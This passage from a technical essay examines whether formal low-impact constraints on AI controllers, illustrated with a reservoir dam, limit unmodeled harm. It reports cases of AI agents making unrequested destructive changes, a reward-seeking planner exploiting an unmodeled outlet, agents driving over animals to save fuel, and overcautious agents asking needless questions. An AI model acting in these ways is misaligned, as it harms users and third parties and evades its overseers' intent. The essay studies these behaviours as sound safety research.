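| Decide whether any system could satisfy a HyperLTL formula | Formulas that begin with ∀ and then use ∃ | Undecidable |
| Build a controller from a HyperLTL formula alone | General case | Undecidable |
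| Remove choices from a given finite model until it satisfies a HyperLTL formula | General case | Decidable |
| Check a HyperPCTL formula on a Markov chain | General case | Polynomial in the size of the chain, PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers |
| Check a HyperPCTL formula on a Markov decision process | Schedulers with memory and randomness | Undecidable |
| Check a HyperPCTL formula on a Markov decision process | One scheduler quantifier, no memory or randomness | NP-complete for "some scheduler", coNP-complete for "every scheduler" |

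The HyperLTL results are in Finkbeiner's survey, and the last three rows come from the two HyperPCTL papers. *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ₁¹-complete* (2021) proves that deciding whether any system could satisfy a HyperLTL formula is Σ₁¹-complete, which is far harder than the halting problem.

These results are less of an obstacle to checking impact limits than they seem. The undecidable HyperLTL problems concern formulas with no model attached, but a verifier always has a model. If the AI system's policy is fixed, the verifier doesn't have to quantify over schedulers either, because a finite-memory policy applied to a finite Markov decision process gives a finite Markov chain. Hard cases remain when the model leaves other people's choices open, as it does under Knightian uncertainty. Even then, a tool can solve some individual problems. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*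 (2020) gives one algorithm that considers a larger set of schedulers than can really occur and another that considers only schedulers up to a fixed size.

A fixed time limit also makes checking easier. A seven-day plan never returns to an earlier state, so its model has no loops, and for such models the complexity of the "some baseline run" problem drops from PSPACE to NP or coNP. Bounded model checking explores a system only to a set depth and normally misses later violations, but a depth of seven covers the whole week.

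Designers can also solve the decidable construction problem directly. Finkbeiner describes a method that first finds the most permissive strategy that satisfies the ordinary safety rule, then removes the steps that violate the hyperproperty. At the dam, the first stage would keep every release that holds the volume between 450 and 550, and the second would discard those that create a gap of more than 5.

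When exact calculation is too slow, tools can simulate runs of the system instead. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) uses a variant logic in which a formula names the sampled paths, so a probability can apply to a pair of runs. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) applies a Bayesian version of the method to systems with several agents. The resulting statistical estimates are weaker than proofs but can still support a bound on risk.

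### Certificates for continuous systems

Water volume is continuous, so a verifier can't list every pair of states. Control engineers instead use a certificate, which is a function whose existence implies the property and which is much easier to check than to find. For a deviation limit, the certificate is a function of both states that bounds the gap between them.

Incremental stability is one property that such functions can establish. A system has it if any two runs with the same inputs converge, wherever they start, and if a small difference in inputs causes only a small lasting difference in states. The simple reservoir lacks this property because its gap never shrinks by itself. Suppose instead that seepage removes 2% of the volume each day. The gap then follows

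d(t+1) = 0.98 · d(t) + 10 − u(t)

If the AI system releases 10.1 a day forever, the gap approaches 0.1/0.02 = 5 units but never passes it. Without seepage, the gap would pass 5 units after 50 days. So if an engineer can prove incremental stability, a limit on daily releases also limits the gap indefinitely.

In some systems, small differences grow over time. If a model multiplied every gap by 1.5 each day, a difference of 0.5 would exceed 5 within six days. Over a long enough period, a verifier using a chaotic model would reject almost any departure from the baseline, however harmless.

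Approximate bisimulation is a relation between the states of two different models. Related states must have outputs within some distance ε of each other, and whenever either model takes a step, the other must have a step that keeps the pair related. If only one model has to match the other's steps, the relation is an approximate simulation, the continuous counterpart of the matching game.

Approximate bisimulation lets engineers check the constraint on a simple model and transfer the result to a detailed one. Suppose a one-line reservoir model stays within 0.5 of a detailed hydraulic model under every plan and inflow. The AI run and the baseline run can each be off by 0.5, so a schedule that meets a limit of 4 in the simple model meets a limit of 5 in the detailed one. The schedule that starts with 12 and 12 just passes. The method would suit the coarse physics models that Dalrymple and colleagues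 propose, but it covers only the variables in the detailed model.

### Learned controllers

Many AI controllers are neural networks, which people cannot check by reading. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to certify the stability and safety of such controllers with a tool that computes bounds on a network's outputs from bounds on its inputs. It also covers training a controller together with its certificate, using any counterexamples the tool finds.

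The reservoir rule would suit this kind of tool. The network receives the volume and the gap d, and the verifier has to show that its release always lies between d + 5 and d + 15. For gaps between 0 and 1, for example, it is enough to show that every release lies between 6 and 15. Ten such checks, one for each unit interval from −5 to 5, would cover all permitted gaps, though a network whose releases come close to the limits might need finer intervals.

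*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that also trains the certificate. A neural network learns a candidate from sampled behavior, and a logic solver then checks it against the full model, so an error in training can't produce a false proof. Abate's work covers general models with randomness and physical dynamics. Because self-composition combines two runs into one larger system, the method should apply to impact limits too, though with twice as many state variables. Ammann makes neural certificates a central part of ARIA's planned toolkit, for systems too large and interconnected for hand-written proofs.

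Little research exists so far on hyperproperties for learned controllers. *HypRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train control policies for hyperproperties. This could make a controller more likely to pass a paired check, but training toward a requirement doesn't prove that the controller meets it.

Scale is the main practical limit. A circuit with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible states, and two copies together have about a trillion. Tools avoid listing every state, but the search still gets harder. Finkbeiner reports that many current algorithms focus on finite-state hardware and that infinite-state software remains a challenge. The engine controller, the closest demonstration to an impact limit, has one input and one output. For neural networks, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale and the narrow range of properties that tools can express as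 problems. For reinforcement learning, it lists the problem of finding correct, useful abstractions of the environment. A paired check of a simple controller on a small model is feasible now, but there is little evidence yet that one is feasible for a general-purpose agent.

### A fact about two runs of the model

A successful check proves that two runs of the model stay close together, given the baseline and the inputs they share. It does not prove that the river itself changes little, because both runs leave out the same things. Neither run records the lower outlet, for example, so a week of releases through it still gives a difference of zero.

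Giving both runs the same inflow assumes that nothing the AI system does can affect the inflow. Suppose farms upstream notice Monday's larger release and pump an extra unit a day from Tuesday onward. Under the schedule that passed, the gap would now be −2, −5, −4, −3, −4, −5 and −6, which breaks the limit on the last day. The proof would still be correct, but only for a model in which the farms don't react. Ammann expects people's attention to shift toward specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up. In a paired check, the list of shared inputs needs particular care, because wrongly sharing an input can hide an effect, while wrongly leaving one free makes every plan fail.

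More elaborate formulas can also test only the events that the model names. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour use HyperPCTL to express the idea that one event causes another by raising its probability. To avoid concluding that a falling barometer causes storms, they add a condition that excludes cases in which a third event, such as a drop in air pressure, accounts for both. In a model that includes the barometer but not air pressure, the falling barometer would still count as the cause of the storm.

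## Whether small modeled change implies small change elsewhere

A paired check can prove that the reservoir's volume stays within 5 units of where the operator would have kept it. People want that proof because they hope that a lake close to its normal level will also keep the river's temperature, the fish and everything else close to normal. Two assumptions turn this hope into a theorem. Let M stand for the modeled variables and U for the unmodeled ones. Suppose the AI system's output affects U only through M, which is the screening-off assumption, and a change of one unit in M changes U by at most L. Then a deviation of δ in M produces a deviation of at most Lδ in U. If the output can also change U by some other route, by up to ε, the bound becomes

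Lδ + ε

The verifier establishes δ. Whether the constraint also limits unmodeled harm depends on how small L and ε are, and relying on it to do so requires some way of knowing their sizes.

### Proving the bound

The proof needs a way to measure how far apart two forecasts are. The Wasserstein distance works well because it has the same units as the variable. It is the smallest average gap that can be achieved by pairing the possible outcomes of one forecast with those of the other. For example, the volume might be 490 or 500 with equal odds under the AI system, and 495 or 505 with equal odds under the operator. Pairing 490 with 495 and 500 with 505 gives an average gap of 5. The other pairing gives 10, so the distance is 5.

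Write W for this distance, and hold the weather and all other outside influences fixed, as the paired check does. Let p be the distribution of M under the AI system and q its distribution under the baseline. For each value m of the modeled variables, let K_AI(m) be the distribution of U when the AI system is in charge and K_base(m) the distribution when the operator is. The proof uses three conditions:

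- W(p, q) ≤ δ, which the verifier proves.
- W(K_base(m), K_base(m′)) ≤ L · |m − m′| for all values m and m′, which limits how sharply U responds to M.
- W(K_AI(m), K_base(m)) ≤ ε for every m. Under strict screening-off ε is zero, because once m is fixed it makes no difference to U who is in charge.

In a hypothetical intermediate world, M behaves as it does under the AI system, but U responds to M as it does under the operator.

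1. The AI system's world and the halfway world have the same distribution of M. At each value of M, their distributions of U are at most ε apart, so overall they are at most ε apart.
2. The halfway world and the baseline world differ only in M. Match their values of M so that the average gap is at most δ. Within each pair, the distributions of U differ by at most L times the gap, so the average difference is at most Lδ.

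The distance between the AI system's world and the baseline is at most the sum of these two distances, Lδ + ε. Averaging over all possible weather doesn't increase this bound.

Vuckovic (2026), in *Propagation of Chaos for Nonlinear Markov Chains*, proves both steps for Markov kernels in general, which are rules that assign a probability distribution to each starting value. Vuckovic also proves that the worst case over single values equals the worst case over whole distributions, so no proof could replace L with a smaller number without using more information about the river.

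Effects can also build up over several steps. *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* describes a coefficient that plays the role of L for one step of a process, and the coefficient for several steps is at most the product of the one-step coefficients. Suppose the volume gap adds at most 1 tonne a day to the difference in algae downstream. If half of any existing difference disappears each day, the difference never exceeds 2 tonnes. If the existing difference instead grows by 20% a day, it can reach 12.9 tonnes after a week, even though the volume gap has stayed within its limit.

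### One degree or seven

Suppose U is the temperature of the river below the dam. When the lake is low, its cold bottom layer lies closer to the upper outlet, so each unit of volume changes the river's temperature by up to 0.2 °C. With L = 0.2 and δ = 5, the bound is 1 °C. If fish eggs can tolerate a change of 2 °C, the volume limit protects them even though nobody mentioned fish in the specification, as a catch-all constraint is supposed to do.

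Now suppose that the AI system also chooses the outlet, and that water from the lower one is up to 6 °C colder. Then ε = 6 and the bound is 7 °C. A schedule that releases 10 a day through the lower outlet has no volume deviation, so it passes the check but cools the river by 6 °C. Cutting δ from 5 to 1 lowers the bound only from 7 °C to 6.2 °C, and cutting it to zero still leaves 6 °C.

A limit on modeled change can even push a planner toward the unmodeled route. Suppose the lower outlet feeds a more powerful turbine, and the AI system is rewarded for generating electricity. The volume limit stops it from releasing much more water, so switching outlets becomes the best remaining way to earn more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is a related warning about what strong optimizers do to attributes their objectives omit. So ε has to cover the worst plan the system could find, and its typical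 size across plans that people would propose is a poor guide.

The deviation δ also has to cover every modeled variable that U responds to. The volume limit of 5 still allowed one plan whose daily release differed from the operator's by 10. If each unit of release changes the river's temperature by 0.3 °C, that difference can add 3 °C to the 1 °C change caused by the volume, even with the lower outlet closed.

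### A version that needs no L

Total variation, a different distance between forecasts, is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under the two forecasts. If the AI system raises the chance of a volume above 510 from 20% to 23%, and no other event's probability changes by more, the total variation is 0.03.

*Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) sets out the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that covers this distance and a family of related ones. Two distributions never move further apart when both pass through the same random process, which here is the river's response to the modeled variables. Under strict screening-off, U can't differ by more than M does, so a total variation of 0.03 in M means that no unlisted harm becomes more than 3 percentage points more likely. This bound holds even if we don't know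 how fish respond to volume. If the output also has a direct route to U, the bound increases by that route's effect in total variation.

This would be an ideal catch-all guarantee, but it is rarely useful when a plan is certain to change something. If the volume will definitely be 495 instead of 500, the probability of "the volume is 495" goes from 0 to 1, so the total variation is 1, its maximum, and the bound allows anything. A change to 499.999 gives the same result.

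Random inflow lowers the total variation between the two plans only if the comparison leaves out the inflow itself. Suppose the operator's volume on day 7 is equally likely to be anywhere between 486 and 514. A plan that leaves the lake 5 units lower shifts this 28-unit range by 5, so the total variation for volume alone is 5/28, or about 0.18. But the model also includes the inflow, and anyone who knows the week's inflow can tell the two plans apart exactly from the volume, so the total variation for volume and inflow together is 1 again.

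A noisy process can bring two forecasts closer together. Dobrushin's contraction coefficient measures how much the gap between them is guaranteed to shrink, and a value of 1 means no shrinkage is guaranteed. According to *Doeblin Curves* (2026), the coefficient often equals 1, but more detailed "Dobrushin curves" can still reveal some shrinkage in those cases.

The version without L works best when the AI system rarely departs from the baseline. Suppose a separate program picks one week in 100 at random, carries out the AI system's plan that week, and runs the operator's schedule, including the usual outlet, in all the others. If the AI system has no other influence, the chance of any consequence in a given week, including those of the lower outlet, changes by at most 1 percentage point. But the AI system then does useful work in only one week in 100.

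Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares the probability of each combination of values separately, so it can be small when total variation is large. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely without the AI, and a million entirely different ones are equally likely with it. No single probability changes by more than one in a million, so their penalty is tiny, but the total variation is 1. Their penalty does detect an AI that makes one outcome nearly certain, which was their main worry, and they suggest that other versions could also work.

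### Why the model can't supply L or ε

A unit of volume might change the river temperature by 0.2 °C below one dam and by 2 °C below an identical dam on another river. The equation x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) − u(t) describes both dams equally well, so every proof based on it applies to both, and none can show that L is below 2. Such a proof can't establish ε either, because a dam with one outlet and a dam with two have the same equation. A proof can use L and ε as premises, but the evidence for them has to come from outside the model.

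Economists have reached a similar result about screening-off, which they call surrogacy. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) study how to estimate a program's long-term effect before anyone has observed it. One dataset records who received the program and their short-term results, and another records short-term and long-term results but not who received the program. They prove that with such data, surrogacy and their other assumptions have no testable implications. If surrogacy may fail and the long-term outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. If the direct effect is at most c, the estimate could be off by as much as c times a factor that never exceeds 1. Like ε, c has to come from outside the data. The same problem arises for a dam whose logs record releases and volumes but never temperatures.

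A more rigorous model of the dam doesn't necessarily help. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to verify that some world models are sound abstractions of physical law. Their definition uses a relation that links each state of a detailed system to the states of a simpler model that represent it. The abstraction is sound if the simpler model allows for everything the detailed system can do, once the relation translates it.

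Suppose the detailed system tracks volume, outlet and temperature, and the abstraction keeps only volume. Releasing 10 units through either outlet lowers the volume by the same amount, so the abstraction is sound. A proof about volume in the simple model therefore holds in the detailed one. But the simple state is the same whether the river is at 14 °C or 8 °C, so soundness guarantees nothing about temperature.

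L isn't well defined for harms that nobody has thought of. Someone has to choose a distance for U, which means deciding how a degree of cooling compares with a dead fish or a lost job. A single L for "everything else" would need such a comparison for every unlisted variable. In practice, people can only estimate L for variables they have already named.

Even for named variables, a small change can have a large effect if it crosses a tipping point. Suppose the lake spills into a side channel when its volume reaches 512, which washes away 100 nests. If the operator's schedule would have reached 511.9 and the AI system's plan reaches 512.1, a gap of 0.2 destroys 100 nests, or 500 per unit. A gap of 0.02 across the same threshold destroys 5,000 per unit, and the ratio grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so no finite L covers every case.

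Uncertainty about the spill level can make L finite again, but L then bounds only the average loss. If the spill level is equally likely to be anywhere in a 20-unit range, a 5-unit gap has at most a 25% chance of containing it. The expected loss is then at most 25 nests, so L is 5 nests per unit. Even a one-in-four chance of losing all 100 nests satisfies this bound. Engineers can do better if they know roughly where the thresholds are and keep the system away from them, much as a confident-region limit keeps it where the model is accurate. L then has to hold only in the region that avoids the thresholds.

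### Markov blankets, mediators and surrogates

In 1988 Judea Pearl introduced the term Markov blanket for a set of variables that screens off a given variable from the rest of a system, meaning that once the set is known, the variable is independent of everything else. An engineer can check screening-off in a causal graph, which has arrows from causes to effects, by looking for any chain of arrows that runs from the AI system's output to U without passing through M. A graph that includes the outlet shows such a chain to the river's temperature.

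The answer depends on how accurate the graph is. If the operator has always used the upper outlet, the dam's records can't show how temperature varies with the choice of outlet. An algorithm that searched those records for a Markov blanket would omit that choice, and the AI system could be the first to use a different outlet.

Mediation analysis divides an effect into an indirect part, which passes through a measured intermediate variable called a mediator, and a direct part, which reaches the outcome by other routes. Screening-off means that the direct part is zero. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, distinguish three ways in which the assumptions behind surrogacy can fail, each of which could happen at the dam:

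- A hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. This is the case of the operators who used the lower outlet only in cool weeks.
- A hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. For example, sunny weather might lower the lake and warm the river.
- The action affects the outcome directly, as the lower outlet does.

Hung and Chen's method can correct for the hidden factors given indirect measurements of them, such as test scores that reflect a trainee's ability. Its estimates came close to the results of a real experiment on Job Corps, an American training program. But the method still assumes that there is no direct effect. They write that a direct effect is "fundamentally unidentified" if nobody has observed the action and the outcome together.

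Hidden factors matter even without a direct effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that short-term outcomes can carry all of a treatment's effect and still give misleading predictions. At the dam, a hidden factor such as sunshine would lead to a wrong estimate of L. Suppose that in sunny weeks the lake is 10 units lower and the sun warms the river by 3 °C. If the lower lake by itself would cool the river by 5 °C, the records show a net cooling of 2 °C for 10 units, or 0.2 °C per unit. The true value of L is 0.5, so a volume limit of 5 allows 2.5 °C of cooling instead of the 1 °C predicted from the records.

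Medicine has long relied on screening-off, because many drug trials measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood sugar, instead of the outcomes that matter to patients. The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, described in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Doctors hoped that suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths, so they gave 755 patients one of two drugs that suppress them and 743 a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die from an irregular heartbeat.

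Other fields have had similar failures. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* cites fluoride treatment for osteoporosis, which made bones denser but increased fractures. Researchers call such cases the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate measure associated with better outcomes but harms patients. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, standard tests of a surrogate can't fully rule out the paradox.

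These cases became famous because they failed, so they don't show how often screening-off fails. A broader comparison in *Surrogate endpoints in trials* found that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimated health benefits by more than 40%. This suggests modest failures are common, even in a field that studies its surrogates carefully. The evidence is mostly about ε, because a drug can bypass the surrogate just as the lower outlet bypasses the volume.

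### Closing the unmodeled channels

The most reliable way to make ε small is to remove the AI system's other ways of affecting the world, as the limit on reach did by leaving the lower outlet disconnected. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish their approach, which verifies what the AI sends, from older proposals for "boxing" an AI, which limit the channels through which it can act. Given the bound, a low-impact constraint needs both, because verifying the output establishes δ and limiting the channels reduces ε.

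The AI system's remaining means of control has to match the model exactly. The reservoir model records only daily totals, so it treats releasing 10 units over a day and releasing them in one hour as the same action, but the one-hour release could sweep away a campsite. Engineers can prevent this by having a simple program spread each day's total evenly over 24 hours, so that the AI system controls only the seven numbers in the model.

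Armstrong and Levinstein apply a similar idea to an AI that sends messages. They exempt the message itself from the impact limit and require the rest of the world to look as it would if the AI were absent and a random source had sent the same message. The limit then discourages the AI from affecting the world except through the message. They warn that the message can still be very dangerous, so people have to judge its contents by other means, which is much easier for seven release volumes than for a page of advice.

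Some routes to change outside the model remain even when an AI system's outputs are restricted. For example, if an AI system runs a dam, locking the valves does not stop the agency from sending its night staff home.

### Testing the assumption in the field

Engineers can estimate L and ε by experiment if they measure U. To estimate L, they can vary the volume with the outlet fixed and record the river's temperature. To estimate ε, they can keep the volume on schedule and vary everything else the AI system could control. An hour's release through the lower outlet, outside spawning season, would reveal most of the 6 °C difference.

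Athey and colleagues ran such a test with data from GAIN, a job program for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside County, the program randomly assigned 4,405 people to receive its services and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed both groups for nine years. The program raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to predict this figure from Riverside's early results alone, using records of 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early results relate to later ones.

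| Quarters of early results | Effect on employment so far (points) | Predicted nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With one quarter of results, the prediction missed most of the effect. Direct tests showed that with three quarters or fewer, the program still affected long-term employment in ways that the early results didn't capture. With six quarters, the prediction was close. This is good evidence that screening-off can be nearly true when the measured variables are rich enough, and it supports Armstrong and Levinstein's strategy of monitoring a huge number of diverse ones. But the researchers could confirm that the prediction was close only because someone had recorded the long-term outcome.

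Athey and colleagues propose a "library" of short-term measures that have predicted long-term results in earlier studies. Dam operators could similarly list the variables that were enough to predict harm to fish at other dams.

A library works best for new programs that resemble old ones. Athey and colleagues show how it can fail with an example from online advertising. If past ads were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait ad attracts clicks without making anyone want the product. A planner that searches for the best-scoring plan is likely to find the equivalent of clickbait, so tests on ordinary plans underestimate ε for the plans a strong optimizer would choose.

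### Watching omitted variables

A thermometer in the river costs little and doesn't require a model of how the lake mixes. Suppose the engineers assume that ε is zero and the bound on cooling is 1 °C. If the river cools by 6 °C compared with a similar river nearby, one of the premises is wrong, even though the verifier's proof about volume is correct. The mismatch, like an impossible inflow reading, is a reason to hand control to the backup.

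Small effects take longer to detect. If the daily difference between the two rivers varies randomly by about 2 °C, a 6 °C drop is obvious within a day or two. An effect of 0.5 °C would take about 64 independent days to reach twice the standard error, and the spawning season may be over by then. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has started, and only in variables that are being measured.

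### Asking how wrong the assumption could be

Even if nobody can test screening-off, analysts can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) recommends this method for mediation analysis, whose assumptions no data can confirm. The analyst assumes a hidden variable, varies how strongly it is related to the mediator and the outcome, and sees how the estimated direct and indirect effects change.

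Other methods give bounds directly. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) bounds the direct and indirect effects when a hidden factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, without assuming a mathematical form for that factor's influence. This problem can arise even in a randomized experiment, because researchers can randomize the treatment but often can't randomize the mediator. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) covers a hidden factor that affects the treatment and the outcome but not the mediator. The analyst must supply two numbers that describe how strong the factor's influence could be.

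Experts can use these methods to work out how large a hidden influence would make the plan unsafe, but not how large the influence actually is. If the fish eggs tolerate 2 °C and the volume limit is 5, the plan is safe as long as 5L + ε ≤ 2. With L at 0.2, direct effects on the river must stay at or below 1 °C. With L at 0.5, as in the example with sunny weeks, a volume change within the limit could cool the river by 2.5 °C, which is already too much. The engineers can then ask a hydrologist whether anything the AI system controls could change the river's temperature by more than 1 °C without changing the lake's volume. A hydrologist who knows the dam would probably mention the lower outlet.

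## How much useful work a strict limit leaves

A tighter limit on the modeled variables lowers the bound on unmodeled harm, so a cautious engineer will want a small one. But at a limit of zero the reservoir system has to copy the operator's schedule exactly, so the agency gains nothing by using it. Suppose each unit of water earns 2 points on days 1, 3, 5 and 7, when electricity is expensive, and 1 point on the other days. The operator releases 10 units a day and earns 110 points a week. An AI system that must also release 70 units in total, and must keep the volume within δ of the operator's, can earn at most 110 + 6δ. A limit of 1 allows 116 points and a limit of 5 allows 140, but the 140-point plan leaves the riverbed dry on three days.

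### The charge of paralysis

When Dalrymple and colleagues posted their 2024 paper on an online forum, critics replied that a constraint cautious enough to be safe would prevent an AI system from doing anything useful. One commenter asked, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?" Suppose each model has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting that a harmless plan will do harm, and the models err independently. The chance that the plan passes all 100 models in a set is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 models, it is about 0.004%.

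Critics also described a more active kind of paralysis, in which the AI system forces the world onto whichever path its specification rates least harmful. People's choices add uncertainty, so a system that has to keep the chance of a flood or drought very low might try to control how much water every farm pumps.

Supporters answer that errors in such a set of models are rarely independent, because the models mostly differ in details that don't matter. One supporter compared this to picking a random building on earth. The odds of any particular floor plan may be below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. A million models of the river could differ on where each fish swims and still all predict that a release of 10 keeps the lake in range. The supporter added that engineers already prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modeling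 the whole climate.

This works for narrow specifications but less well for an AI that writes code, one of the critics' examples. If the world model can't distinguish a program with an undiscovered security flaw from a safe one, a cautious verifier has to reject both, however many models it uses. To approve the safe program, the verifier needs a model nearly as capable as the AI it checks.

A defender of the plan conceded that it would most likely fail by producing an AI that does nothing, but thought designers could specify some valuable tasks without paralysis. For example, robots could install solar panels without injuring animals or permanently altering existing structures, and talk to people only through a fixed script. The defender suggested preventing lock-in by penalizing a plan for settling facts that its goal leaves open. At the dam, designers could compare the plan's results with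 ordinary weeks in which the volume happened to stay in range. Farms pump varying amounts in those weeks, so a plan that made every farm pump the same amount would score badly. A critic replied that people want some of those extra facts settled, since no specification contains everything they care about.

A strict limit doesn't cause paralysis in the solar-panel task because someone has named the animals, the structures and the script. The paralysis objection is stronger against a catch-all limit, which counts every change.

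### A price or a ceiling

A system with an impact penalty scores each plan as its gain minus λ times its impact, where λ is the weight on impact. Doing nothing scores 0, so a plan beats it only if λ is below the plan's gain divided by its impact. For a plan with a gain of 3 and an impact of 0.5, this threshold is 6. At λ = 4 the plan scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the system acts, but at λ = 8 it scores 3 − 4 = −1 and the system does nothing.

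With several plans available, a higher λ first pushes the system toward gentler plans and then stops it altogether:

| Plan | Gain | Impact | Threshold for λ | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −9.5 |
| Medium | 2.2 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −5.3 |
| Small | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

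Under a hard impact limit of 0.3, the system picks the medium plan, which has the highest gain of the allowed plans. No penalty weight λ leads to that choice, because the large plan beats the medium one whenever λ is below 4 and the small plan beats it whenever λ is above 1.

A large enough gain can also outweigh a penalty. At λ = 8, an impact of 0.5 carries a penalty of 4 points, so a plan with that impact and a gain of 5 goes ahead. An impact ceiling of 0.3 blocks the same plan regardless of its gain.

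A ceiling can make a task impossible. Suppose a fire crew needs a release of 18 units on the first day. This would put the volume 8 below the operator's, so no plan can both supply the water and stay within a limit of 5. Under a penalty, the system could release the water and incur the penalty. With a ceiling, a verifier can at least detect the conflict in advance and compute that 8 is the smallest limit that allows the task, and a person can then decide whether to grant an exception. I expect most operators would prefer that to a penalty the system can incur without asking.

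### Relaxing the limit until the system acts

Nobody can calculate the right λ from first principles, because it converts impact into task points and both scales are partly arbitrary. One practice is to start with a λ so high that the system does nothing and lower it until the system begins to do useful work. Krakovna and colleagues did something similar in their tests on future tasks, choosing the highest weight that still let the agent finish its task.

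This practice has a serious flaw, because the system first carries out the plan with the highest ratio of gain to measured impact, and a harmful plan can have a very high ratio if the model misses the harm. For example, a fourth plan in the table might use the lower outlet to drive a more powerful turbine, with a gain of 1.2 and a measured impact of only 0.02, which gives it a threshold of 60. If the designers start at λ = 100 and halve it, the system does nothing at 100 and opens the lower outlet at 50. They may well stop there, because the system now gains something with almost no measured impact. The small plan doesn't overtake the outlet plan until λ falls below 10, so any λ between 10 and 60 leads to the dead fish eggs, even though it seems more cautious than a lower value.

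A λ that worked in testing can also be too low later, when a higher-reward plan becomes available. Designers can reduce both risks by checking what the system does at each setting and keeping the domain-specific limits in force throughout. Overman and Bayati's automatic rule, which aims at a target failure rate, raises λ after failures and lowers it after safe actions.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

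Several 2026 studies measure how often language-model agents make changes nobody asked for, and how much useful work is lost by preventing those changes. None of the agents was under a formal low-impact constraint, but the studies are the best available evidence on how caution and usefulness trade off in current systems.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write and run commands on a computer. They took existing coding tasks, made a small, innocent change to the wording, and wrote a hidden test for one specific harm. They kept a task only if an agent both completed it and caused the harm. In one example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and doesn't add the same text twice if it runs again. The agent meets the request by emptying the second file.

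From 1,046 such cases, they selected the 150 that AI judges rated highest and tried them on four stronger agents that had played no part in building the test. On average, these agents completed 95.1% of the tasks correctly, but only 37.0% without causing the designated harm. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 44.7% without it. Because the tasks had already led weaker agents to cause harm, these figures don't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary work. They do show that agents can complete most tasks correctly and still often cause harm, and that tasks that led weaker agents to cause harm can do the same with stronger ones.

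*Task Success Is Not Enough* tests models for unauthorized changes during office tasks. On 115 of the harder tasks, three models were told to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the workspace or changing anything the user hadn't named. With this instruction, unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, while the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

For GPT-5.4, the instruction cut the runs with unauthorized changes from 21 to 6 and the completed tasks from 110 to 91. Preventing those 15 runs is worth losing 19 tasks if a run with unauthorized changes is more than about 1.3 times as bad as an unfinished task. The loss is probably overstated, because the test ended when the model asked a question, and a real user would often say yes. A milder instruction, to list all intended changes before making them, reduced completed tasks by only 5, but it prevented only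 6 runs with unauthorized changes, which could be chance.

The experimenters also counted needless questions on tasks that were clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorized changes overall, but it also asked needless questions most often, in 17.3% of the clear tasks, so its good record came partly from hesitation.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is fine to carry out and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of 17 models, the best passed 59.5% of the pairs and 13 passed fewer than half. In a typical failure, the agent cancelled a flight before finding that the requested replacement wasn't available. Ability to do the tasks was largely unrelated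 to knowing when not to do them, which suggests that general progress in capability won't fix the problem by itself.

### What agents give up to avoid harm

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit amount of fuel needed to avoid a side effect. Nine language models each drove a pair of simulated tractors to harvest corn. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the program stopped and let the model choose between driving over it, which used no extra fuel, and swerving, which usually used 2 units. The tractors had more than enough fuel to finish without hitting anything. The models' instructions listed three scoring criteria: crops delivered, teamwork, and conduct as "a moral agent", which was left undefined.

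The models drove over 0.4% to 98.8% of the animals they met. All nine steered around nearly every rock, since hitting one would have used 10 units of fuel, so they understood the controls. Caution didn't have to reduce the harvest much. GPT-5.6 Terra killed 3 animals in 712 encounters and still delivered the most crops. GPT-5.6 Sol also avoided 99% of the hay bales, even though steering around them used resources and flattening them carried no penalty, and it harvested nearly as much as Terra.

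The amount of fuel needed to swerve affected some models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when swerving took 1 unit of fuel and 39% when it took 8, so a large enough gain can outweigh a concern for side effects.

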